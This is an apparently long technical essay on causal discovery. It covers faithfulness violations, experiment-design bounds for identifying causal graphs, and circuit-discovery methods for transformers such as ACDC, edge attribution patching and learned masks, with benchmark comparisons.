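In a much-discussed example from Germund Hesslow, contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a certain chemical in the blood, but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. The two effects might be equal in size, but nothing in the example makes them equal, so the measure-zero argument still has some force here.

The argument for faithfulness is weaker when something pushes the effects towards balance. Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover made this objection about policy. In Steel's version, a city improves its roads, so people drive faster and more of them would die in accidents. To prevent this, the city hires extra police to enforce the speed limit, and can afford just enough of them to offset the harm. Improving the roads then appears to have no effect on deaths because the city chose its policy to produce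 that result.

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, extends the objection to living things. The rational numbers also have measure zero among the reals, yet people encounter them constantly because they don't pick numbers at random from the number line. Organisms don't get their coefficients at random either. Those whose internal mechanisms balance badly tend to die, so biologists mostly study organisms whose mechanisms balance well.

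Andersen's example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the salinity of the water changes with tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the internal balance of ions steady. The slugs can also seal off their outer tissue. This is a less clear case of cancellation because it stops the exchange with the water instead of offsetting it. External and internal salinity are therefore independent over the whole range in which the slugs normally live. Pearl defends faithfulness on the grounds that a small change in the coefficients would destroy a coincidental independence, but this defence does not apply to a system that compensates for such changes.

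Weinberger replies that the supposed counterexamples leave out a variable. Coefficients are constants within a model, so calling a combination of them probable makes sense only if they depend on something that varies. In Steel's city example, they depend on the policy that determines both the roadworks and the policing. Once the model includes the policy as a variable, faithfulness holds if, for at least some values of the policy, the paths do not cancel.

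This is a good defence of faithfulness as a principle for choosing variables, but it is less useful to someone with a dataset. The researcher has to know that the extra variable exists, measure it, and have data in which it takes a value that stops the paths from cancelling. Andersen argues that a researcher who doesn't already know the causal structure cannot distinguish genuine violations of faithfulness from apparent ones, and that both lead to the same mistakes.

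Weinberger argues that we have explanatory and predictive reasons to prefer a model that can account for the data without relying on cancellations that no process has arranged. He does not claim that such cancellations are improbable.

### Weaker assumptions

Some cancellations leave evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that both paths from X to Y have a step in the middle:

$$A = X + N_A, \qquad B = X + N_B, \qquad Y = A - B + N_Y.$$

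The effects of X through A and through B cancel, so X and Y are independent even though the graph does not imply it. The graph implies two other independences, between X and Y given both A and B, and between A and B given X. PC records the empty set as the separating set for X and Y, which requires arrows from Y into A and B. But it records {X} for A and B, which requires the same arrows to point the other way, from A and B into Y. No DAG implies exactly these three independences, so the researcher can tell that faithfulness has failed.

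Adjacency faithfulness is the part of faithfulness that requires adjacent variables to be dependent given every conditioning set. It holds in this example and is enough to recover the skeleton. Orientation faithfulness concerns triples I − K − J in which I and J are not adjacent. If K is a collider, I and J must be dependent given every set that contains K. Otherwise, they must be dependent given every set that excludes K. The example violates this condition because A is not a collider on X → A → Y, but X and Y are independent given the empty set.

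A variant called conservative PC needs only adjacency faithfulness. It checks all the relevant separating sets instead of stopping at the first, and leaves a triple undecided if the middle variable is in some of them but not others. In the example, A is in the separating set {A, B} but not in the empty set, so the algorithm leaves X − A − Y undecided. It still finds the arrows from A and B into Y. The arrows it draws are correct, but it may draw fewer than PC would.

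Neither of these steps resolves the original example, in which X and Y are adjacent and independent. Triangle faithfulness excludes such cases directly. It applies to any three mutually adjacent variables. If one of them is a collider between the other two, those two must be dependent given every set that includes it. If it is not a collider, they must be dependent given every set that omits it. As Weinberger explains, Zhang and Spirtes proved in *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference* (2008) that if no triangle violates this condition, any other failure of faithfulness is detectable. The cancellation among X, Z and Y is undetectable because the collider graph is faithful to the data.

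A quantitative version allows for weak arrows. Under k-triangle-faithfulness, the relevant partial correlations in a triangle must be at least k times the strength of the arrow between the two variables. A tree has no triangles, so it satisfies the assumption however weak its arrows are. Wang (2023), in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*, extended the assumption beyond linear Gaussian models and proved that it allows uniformly consistent inference. The algorithm may miss weak edges and leave some triples marked as ambiguous. It also tests each pair of variables conditional on every subset of the others, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. *The three faces of faithfulness* (2015) describes the same trade-off, finding that full faithfulness also lets algorithms run faster and succeed with smaller samples.

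Causal minimality requires only that every graph made by deleting arrows from the true graph implies some independence absent from the data. The triangle of X, Z and Y meets this condition. Deleting X → Y, for instance, would imply that X and Y are independent given Z, but their partial correlation given Z is −0.94. The collider graph is also minimal, so minimality does not determine which graph is correct without further information. In the result of Peters and colleagues on additive noise models, minimality replaces faithfulness, and the form of the equations provides the further information.

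The sparsest-graph assumption, which philosophers call frugality, is that no graph with fewer edges than the true one satisfies the Markov condition for the data. If all the sparsest graphs belong to one equivalence class, that class is identifiable. This works for the example with A and B, where the only four-edge graphs that fit the data are the true graph and its equivalents. It gives the wrong answer for X, Z and Y, because the collider has two edges and the true graph has three.

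### Rival assumptions

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) that researchers treat faithfulness as the default out of convention. They compare it with covariance-faithfulness, under which a partial correlation is zero exactly when the graph has the corresponding d-separation. Covariance-faithfulness also identifies the graph's equivalence class, and the two assumptions are the same for Gaussian distributions.

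In general, neither faithfulness nor covariance-faithfulness implies the other. One of their examples is a triangle much like the one above, but with non-Gaussian noise. Two adjacent variables are dependent but have zero correlation, so the distribution is faithful but not covariance-faithful. In an example of the reverse case, one variable affects another only by flipping the sign of a fair coin with values +1 and −1. The flip does not change the coin's distribution, so faithfulness fails, yet none of the correlations or partial correlations is zero.

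Kugler and colleagues point out that the measure-zero argument was originally about linear Gaussian models, where it supports both assumptions equally. They also consider both assumptions untestable. That claim is too strong, because some failures of faithfulness are detectable if the Markov condition holds, but it doesn't favor either side.

Kugler and colleagues argue successfully against giving faithfulness priority everywhere, but preferring it can still be justified in a particular subject. If X is symmetric around zero and $Y = X^2 + N$, the two variables are uncorrelated but dependent, so covariance-faithfulness fails and ordinary faithfulness holds. Researchers who expect such relationships have a reason to prefer ordinary faithfulness.

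Their other candidates include the assumptions that the true graph is the only member of its equivalence class and that the order of the variables is known. They suggest that the usual setting, in which the order is unknown, may be the contrived one, since many studies measure variables at known times.

In a transformer, the order of the variables is known. Uhler and colleagues note that a known order removes the faithfulness problem for their three-variable model, because the researcher can test each arrow separately. If X comes before Z and Z before Y, regressing Y on X and Z gives coefficients of −6 for X and 3 for Z, so both arrows are easy to find. The total effect of X on Y is still zero, so an experimenter who sets X and watches only Y will see no change, however large the sample. The experimenter has to hold Z fixed to find the direct effect of −6.

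## How many interventions identify a causal graph

Randomising a variable means setting it to values drawn by chance. Like any intervention, this deletes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it, so it shows what the variable affects but not what affects it.

Suppose observational data have narrowed the graph to the class X − Z − Y. Randomising Z identifies the graph in one experiment, because only Y responds in the chain X → Z → Y, only X responds in the reversed chain, and both respond in the fork. Randomising X identifies the graph only if Z responds, in which case the graph must be X → Z → Y. If nothing responds, the fork and the reversed chain both remain possible. Without the observational data, the experimenter would then not know that X and Z were connected, since randomising X deletes any arrow from Z to X.

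### Two tests for every pair

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments are always enough to find the whole graph. In their setting, an experiment randomises any set of the N variables, independently of one another, and observes the rest. An oracle then reports every independence that the graph implies once the experiment has deleted its arrows. For two variables A and B, the possibilities are A → B, B → A and no arrow. Each experiment provides one of these tests:

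| Variables randomised | Test | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One of them, say A | Directional | Whether A → B |
| Neither | Adjacency | Whether there is an arrow, but not its direction |
| Both | Zero-information | Nothing |

The directional test is positive if A and B stay dependent given every set of other variables. A negative result could mean either B → A or no arrow between them. So each pair needs either a directional test and an adjacency test, or two directional tests that randomise A in one experiment and B in the other.

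Unshielded colliders often reveal an arrow's direction without a directional test, but experimenters can't rely on finding them. Suppose that every pair of variables is adjacent and that A comes immediately before B in the causal order. B's parents are then A and all of A's parents, so by Chickering's rule reversing the arrow between A and B gives an equivalent graph. An experiment that randomises neither variable leaves their parents unchanged, and one that randomises both deletes the arrow. Only an experiment that randomises exactly one of them can therefore distinguish the two graphs.

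If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify a causal graph over N variables, when N is at least three. Each experiment randomises a different variable, so one variable is never randomised. Any two of the randomised variables get directional tests in both directions. The remaining variable gets a directional test with each of the others, and an adjacency test in any experiment that randomises a third variable. With only N − 2 experiments, at least two variables would never be randomised, so there would be no directional test between them.

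Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not improve this worst case. An unlucky experimenter may intervene first on the variable that all the others affect, then on the one that all the remaining variables affect, and so on. Each experiment then finds no effect on any variable not yet intervened on.

### Binary labels and the case of eight variables

Randomising several variables at once is much faster. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, trace the best design to a 1961 result by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Give each variable a binary label with one digit per experiment, where 1 means that the experiment randomises the variable and 0 means that it does not. Two variables get a directional test wherever their labels differ, so every variable needs a different label. Three experiments allow eight labels:

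| Variable | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most pairs also get their second test. For example, C and F get a directional test from F in experiment 1 and one from C in experiment 2, while B and D get an adjacency test in experiment 1 and a directional test in experiment 2.

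The exception is H, which all three experiments randomise. Experiment 1 shows whether H affects D, but the other two randomise both variables and so provide no information about the pair. Since every experiment deletes the arrows into H, none can distinguish D → H from no arrow. A fourth experiment must leave H unrandomised, and the simplest choice is to observe without randomising anything, which tests every pair for adjacency. With seven variables, the experimenter can leave out the label 111, so three experiments are enough.

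The same argument works for any number of experiments. A pair lacks a second test only if all the differences between its labels run in the same direction and there is no digit where both labels are 0. One of the two labels must then consist entirely of ones. If no variable has that label, $m$ experiments can identify the graph of up to $2^m - 1$ variables. The number needed for N variables in the worst case is therefore

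$$\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1.$$

For 100 variables this is 7, compared with 99 if the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time.

### Limits on the size of an experiment

These designs randomise about half the variables in each experiment, which is often impractical. If an experiment can randomise at most K variables, and K is less than N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues show that

$$\left(\frac{N}{K} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2K}\log_2 K$$

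experiments are enough, rounding up where necessary. They divide the variables into N/K groups of size K and randomise every group but one, in turn. This gives a directional test to every pair from different groups and an adjacency test to every pair within a group. The pairs within each group still need directional tests, which take $\log_2 K$ experiments that each randomise half the group. Two groups can share an experiment without exceeding the limit.

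For 16 variables and a limit of four, the formula gives seven experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues call this number necessary in the worst case, but a design based on the later work of Hyttinen and colleagues needs only six. It never randomises one of the variables, and it randomises six others once each, in different experiments. Each of the remaining nine is randomised in one of the first three experiments and one of the last three, with a different pair of experiments for each variable. Every experiment then randomises exactly four variables, all the labels differ, and none consists entirely of ones. Five experiments are too few, because 16 different five-digit labels contain at least 25 ones and the limit allows only 20.

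### Interventional Markov equivalence

An experimenter who stops early still learns something about the graph, and *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) describes exactly what remains undetermined. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the list of sets of variables that the experiments randomise, where the empty set means observation without intervention. Two DAGs are $\mathcal{I}$-Markov equivalent if they can generate the same combinations of distributions, with one distribution for each set in the list.

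Hauser and Bühlmann require that, for each variable, at least one experiment does not randomise it. The three experiments on eight variables violate this condition because they all randomise H. Under this condition, two DAGs are $\mathcal{I}$-Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders and, for each experiment, their skeletons also match after deleting the arrows into the variables it randomises. An experiment therefore determines the direction of every edge between a variable it randomises and one it does not. The rules against new unshielded colliders and cycles may then determine the directions of further edges.

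The proof assumes that every combination of values has positive probability density. This assumption fails in a neural network, whose components depend deterministically on one another, but Hauser and Bühlmann conjecture that the result holds without it.

### Adaptive and cost-limited designs

The worst-case counts assume that every pair of variables might be adjacent. If observation has already ruled out most edges, the experimenter only needs to test the directions of the undirected edges in the CPDAG. *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (Elrefaey and Pan, 2024) surveys designs that exploit this. One design assigns different colours to adjacent variables, then gives a binary label to each colour rather than to each variable. With χ colours, it needs about $\log_2 \chi$ experiments. A tree needs only two colours, so a single experiment that randomises all the variables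 of one colour determines every direction.

Adaptive designs, which choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last, can also greatly reduce the number of experiments needed in sparse graphs. Suppose 127 variables form a line and every edge is undirected. There are no unshielded colliders, so one variable is the source and all the arrows point away from it. Randomising the middle variable shows whether the source is that variable or lies to its left or right, and the remaining half can be searched in the same way. Six one-variable experiments are always enough. A plan fixed in advance would need 63, because it has to randomise at least one end of every edge.

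When every pair of nodes is adjacent, a deterministic adaptive method still needs a directional test for each pair in the worst case, according to Elrefaey and Pan's survey.

The number of experiments may also be the wrong thing to minimise. For seven variables, the design with the fewest experiments uses three and randomises three variables in each, for a total of nine randomisations. Another design uses four experiments with two variables each, for a total of eight, and the one-at-a-time design uses six experiments with one each, for a total of six. An experimenter whose main expense is randomising each variable will prefer the one-at-a-time design.

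Elrefaey and Pan put such choices into an integer program. Each possible experiment $k$ has a cost $C_k$ and a variable $I_k$, which is 1 if the plan includes the experiment and 0 if not. The program minimises

$$\sum_k C_k I_k$$

on the condition that every pair gets at least two of the three useful tests (directional from either side, and adjacency). An exact solution soon becomes hard to compute. Even if no experiment randomises more than half the variables, 8 variables allow 163 possible experiments and 20 allow 616,666. A greedy method that repeatedly adds the experiment covering the most untested pairs is faster but may not find the cheapest plan.

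Other work in their survey starts from a known equivalence class. Finding the cheapest set of experiments that identifies the graph is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), but a greedy algorithm can find a set that costs at most slightly more than twice the minimum. If the budget is too small to identify the whole graph, another approach chooses the one-variable experiments that determine the most edge directions on average.

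### Hard and soft interventions

So far, every intervention has been hard, meaning that it cuts the variable off from all its usual causes. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without removing their influence. In Eberhardt and Scheines's example from *Interventions and Causal Inference*, assigning people's incomes at random would be a hard intervention, and adding $10,000 a year to whatever they already earn would be a soft one. In the factorisation, a hard intervention replaces $P(X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X))$ with a distribution that does not depend on the parents of X, whereas a soft one replaces it with a different distribution that still does.

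If an experimenter can intervene on only one variable at a time, soft interventions also take N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If several soft interventions can run at once, a single experiment is enough. Suppose a coin toss decides who receives the extra $10,000, and income and education are adjacent. The coin affects income directly and is not adjacent to education, so income is an unshielded collider between the coin and education if education affects income, but not if income affects education. Tossing an independent coin for each variable tests every edge in the same way, and the interventions don't interfere with each other's tests because they delete no arrows.

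The single experiment needs more independence tests with larger conditioning sets, and therefore more data. Soft interventions also preserve any correlation due to hidden common causes. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (2025) shows that hard interventions can be more informative when such causes exist, and notes that they are feasible in computer systems. Ablation and patching are hard interventions because they overwrite a component's output regardless of its inputs. Adding a fixed vector to that output would be a soft intervention.

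### When paths cancel

The counts rest on three main assumptions about the graph and its data:

- There are no hidden common causes.
- There are no cycles.
- Causal faithfulness holds in every experiment as well as in observational data.

Without faithfulness, randomising a variable can fail to reveal its direct effect. In the cancellation example, $Z = 2X + N_Z$ and $Y = 3Z - 6X + N_Y$, so randomising X alone has no effect on Y. The direct effect of −6 appears only if the experimenter also controls Z.

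With three variables, two one-variable experiments should be enough to identify the graph. In this example, the result depends on which two the experimenter chooses:

| Variables randomised in turn | Graph that the tests give |
|---|---|
| X, then Y | X → Z → Y, without the direct arrow |
| X, then Z | X → Z → Y and Y → X, which form a cycle |
| Y, then Z | The true graph |

In the first case, neither directional test finds an effect between X and Y, so the experimenter concludes that there is no arrow. In the second, randomising X shows no effect on Y, but X and Y are clearly dependent in the adjacency test, which randomises Z. The only arrow that fits both results runs from Y to X. This creates a cycle, which at least shows that an assumption has failed. The third pair of experiments works because it never relies on the total effect of X on Y.

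### The pair condition for linear models

If all the effects are linear, experiments can identify the graph without faithfulness. Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines's *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (2010) introduced the method, and Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer's *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2012) proved when it works. Their pair condition requires that, for every ordered pair of variables (A, B), at least one experiment randomises A and observes B. This is sufficient to identify all the direct effects, even with cycles (if the system still settles to an equilibrium) and hidden common causes. It is also necessary in general, because if some pair violates it, a model with different coefficients and different hidden common causes can produce the same data.

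The method works by separating paths. Write $t(X \to Y \,\|\, J)$ for the effect of X on Y in an experiment that randomises the set $J$. Every path from X to Y either avoids Z or passes through it, so

$$t(X \to Y \,\|\, X) = t(X \to Y \,\|\, X, Z) + t(X \to Z \,\|\, X)\; t(Z \to Y \,\|\, X, Z).$$

In the example, randomising X gives a total effect of 0 on Y and an effect of 2 on Z. Randomising Z gives an effect of 3 on Y and none on X, so the last term of the equation is also 3. The equation becomes

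$$0 = t(X \to Y \,\|\, X, Z) + 2 \times 3,$$

which gives a direct effect of −6. The experimenter has calculated what would happen if X varied while Z stayed fixed, without ever randomising both together. To rule out effects of Y on the other two variables, the pair condition also requires an experiment that randomises Y.

The condition has a simple meaning in terms of binary labels. For any two variables, each label must have a 1 somewhere that the other has a 0. The largest set of labels with this property consists of those in which half the digits are ones (rounding down), so $m$ experiments can handle $\binom{m}{\lfloor m/2 \rfloor}$ variables. The extra cost is small when experiments can randomise many variables at once:

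| Variables | Experiments with the three assumptions above | Experiments with linearity instead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 7 | 9 |

With one variable per experiment, the number rises only from N − 1 to N.

Linearity is a strong assumption, however, and without it hidden common causes make the problem much harder. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt (2013) compares two graphs. Both contain the chain X → Y → Z, a hidden common cause of X and Z, and another of Y and Z, but only one has a direct arrow from X to Z. Eberhardt constructs a nonlinear model for each graph so that both models satisfy faithfulness but give the same distributions under observation and every one-variable experiment. Randomising X and Y together distinguishes them. More generally, if there may be hidden common causes and the form of the equations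 is unknown, identifying the graph requires, in the worst case, at least one experiment that randomises all the variables but one.

Even that may not be enough without faithfulness. In another of Eberhardt's models, X directly affects Z when the hidden variables are held fixed, but the effect averages out over their values, so no experiment on X, Y and Z can detect the arrow.

A transformer has no hidden variables of this kind, since a researcher can read and set every activation. Path patching changes one head's output while controlling the other heads, which resembles the experiment that randomises all the variables but one. But path patching freezes the other heads at their values on a particular prompt, whereas randomising them would test the connection across many combinations of values.

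## Circuit discovery as the choice of a subgraph of a known graph

A transformer's code and weights specify every component, edge and equation, and no variable is hidden, so anyone who has them already has the answer to the classical discovery problem. Researchers can even overwrite the value passed along a single edge, whereas the experiments in the previous section could only set whole variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, accept that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model.

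Suppose, all the same, that somebody lost the wiring diagram of GPT-2 small and had to recover it by experiment. The model has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, which makes 156 variables. By the worst-case formula of Eberhardt and colleagues, the number of experiments needed is

$$\lfloor \log_2 156 \rfloor + 1 = 8.$$

The formula assumes causal faithfulness, so the experimenter would also have to add a little noise to the components that each experiment does not randomise.

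The eight experiments would yield a graph with arrows between 11,298 of the 12,090 pairs of components (93%). The only pairs without an arrow are heads in the same layer. The graph would be the same if the task were about dates instead of Mary and John, or if the network had random weights and could not complete any sentence.

The graph is so dense because the condition for drawing an arrow is easy to meet. Geiger and colleagues define Y as a parent of X if changing Y changes X for at least one setting of the other variables, even if no prompt produces that setting.

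### Why independence tests fail on activations

Applying the PC algorithm to activations recorded on many IOI prompts is not a reliable way to find the circuit. The algorithm assumes causal faithfulness, which is violated here because the prompt determines every activation.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a small example, the chain X → Y → Z with Y = f(X) exactly. Y is constant once X is known, so Y and Z are independent given X, although an arrow joins them. X and Z are independent given Y, as the chain implies. PC therefore deletes the edges between Z and both other variables, leaving Z unconnected even if it depends strongly on them.

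No other graph would fit such data correctly. In an example from *Factored space models* (2024), X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z is Y plus noise. The same two independences hold: Z is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X. In any DAG, if Y d-separates X from Z and X d-separates Y from Z, then Z is also unconditionally d-separated from X and Y together. But Z depends on them here, so no DAG has d-separations that match the independences.

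A transformer is a more extreme case. Suppose the researcher records the outputs of its components on 1,000 prompts. Each output is a long list of real numbers, which will almost certainly be different for every prompt. The output of any one component therefore identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the output of every other component. This makes any two components independent given any third. The inferred graph has an edge between two components only if no set of other components makes them independent, so it would have no edges.

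The measure-zero argument does not help, because these extra independences hold for any weights. Weaker assumptions that keep adjacency faithfulness, such as the one behind conservative PC, do not help either. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists standard ways adjacency faithfulness fails, including deterministic relations, cancelling paths and XOR connections, where two causes matter only in combination.

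Several researchers have adapted discovery algorithms to detect deterministic relations. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), the earlier methods recover the graph only up to an equivalence class, and most of the papers do not specify which class. Interventions such as patching, which break a variable's dependence on its parents, are the better remedy. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) explains that a deterministic variable's parents can replace it in any conditional distribution, so only such an intervention can identify it.

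### What a researcher has to specify

The remaining problem is to choose a subgraph. Mueller and colleagues point out that the full computation graph is too large to serve as an explanation.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric for it. They decide how finely to divide the network, for example into heads and MLP blocks or into single neurons. Then they patch repeatedly, removing whatever the behaviour does not need.

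Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the patched model as an equation. Each edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ has a switch $i_e$, which is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. Node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \big),$$

where $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on a corrupted prompt and $z_u$ is its output in the current run. With every switch on, this is the full model on the clean prompt, and with every switch off, it is the model on the corrupted one. In between, $z_u$ may differ from its clean value, because $u$ may itself have received some corrupted inputs.

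If $m$ is the metric, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge off, the normalised circuit faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a value of 1 means it matches the full model. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that reach at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

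The correct subgraph therefore depends on the behaviour and its metric, the distribution of prompts, the ablation, and the criterion that trades accuracy against size. In the Greater-Than task, for example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The corrupted prompts have a start year ending in 01. A component that only indicates that a year comes next has much the same output on the original and corrupted prompts, so patching will miss it, but it might be essential under zero ablation.

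The estimand in circuit discovery is the solution to an optimisation problem that the researcher has specified, whereas in causal discovery it is a graph that exists independently of the researcher.

### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It measures how much removing edges changes the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which is zero if two models give every next token the same probability. Let $G$ be the full graph, $H$ the current subgraph and $\tau$ a threshold that the researcher sets.

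1. Start with $H = G$ and put the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node $v$, take the parents one by one. Cut the edge from parent $w$, so that $v$ receives the value that $w$ has on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the cut raises the average $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H)$ by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. After the last node, return $H$.

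On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm. It did poorly when they patched in activations from corrupted prompts, but with zero ablation it recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold. On IOI, it did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence. On Docstring, a task about completing Python documentation, it did well with the task's own metric.

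ACDC is a greedy algorithm that tests each edge only once, in a graph pruned by its earlier decisions. In one experiment, the order in which it tested a node's parents changed the result. It can also go wrong when either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour.

It is also slow, because it requires a separate run over the prompts for each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number of runs therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) overstates this growth as exponential.

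### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues replaced the separate runs with an estimate. For small changes, a function is nearly linear, so its gradient predicts how it will respond. If corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes what $v$ receives from $z_u$ to $z'_u$, the loss $L$ on the clean prompt $s$ changes by approximately

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. One forward pass gives every $z_u$, another gives every $z'_u$, and a single backward pass gives all the gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) thus scores all 32,491 edges for the cost of three passes. It averages the scores over pairs of prompts and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values.

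EAP's estimates are often poor. On Docstring, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. Yet EAP matched the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This is surprising, since ACDC measures the effects that EAP only approximates. Part of the explanation may be that the human circuits are themselves imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. Combining the two methods also helped on Docstring, where using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest gave better results than EAP alone.

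A linear estimate is zero wherever the gradient is zero, even if corrupting the edge changes the loss. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, z)$, and an edge carries $z = -1$ on the clean prompt and $z' = 2$ on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 2, but the function is flat at $-1$, so EAP gives $3 \times 0 = 0$. The same problem rules out KL divergence as the loss. Before any patch, the model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so every gradient is zero.

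Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging gradients over several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the clean and corrupted token embeddings, and scores the edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ now stand for the embeddings of the two prompts and $m$ is the number of steps, usually 5. If the edge's value in the example moves in a straight line with the embeddings, the five points are 1.4, 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and −1. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the others, so the score is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true 2.

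Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. Circuits found using exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both.

### Learned masks

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG judge edges one at a time, but edges can interact. Mask methods optimise over all the edges together, as Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues do in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. They keep the model's weights fixed and use gradient descent to search for a sparse mask that preserves the model's behaviour when the removed edges carry corrupted or average values.

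Gradient descent cannot work directly on switches that are either on or off. Chen and colleagues describe how another method, DiscoGP, gets round this. Each edge has an adjustable number $l_e$, and in each training step the method draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s_e = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_e + G_1 - G_2}{T}\right), \qquad G_i = -\log(-\log U_i),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the temperature $T$ controls how close $s_e$ tends to be to 0 or 1. The forward pass rounds $s_e$ to 0 or 1, and the backward pass ignores the rounding, so that gradients can still reach $l_e$. With these random draws, the method keeps edge $e$ with probability $\sigma(l_e)$. The average of $\sigma(l_e)$ over all edges is therefore the expected share of edges in the circuit, and DiscoGP adds this average to the loss to make the circuit small.

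DiscoGP also uses a different ablation. Edge Pruning lets excluded edges carry patched values, which still contain a good deal of information about the sentence. DiscoGP sets excluded edges to zero, so its circuit has to perform the task alone. Chen and colleagues call such a subgraph a sheaf. A sheaf and an Edge Pruning circuit for the same task solve different problems, so they can differ without either search having failed.

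### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), compared circuit methods on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Their four language models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Every method had to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

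$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model, and a distance of 0 is a perfect match.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a later competition on the same benchmark, with eight new methods from three teams. These are some of the CMD scores from both:

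| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Edge Pruning, starting from EAP-IG scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Average of the method above and three EAP variants | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
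| Integer programming with bootstrapped scores | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG did best on average among the methods in the original comparison. The poor results of exact patching on Qwen-2.5 may be partly due to its long running time, which forced the researchers to use fewer prompts. But *MIB* also points to a more basic limit, which is that even an exact measurement of each edge's effect on its own may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once. UGS avoids this limit by learning a mask, but it did not do best either.

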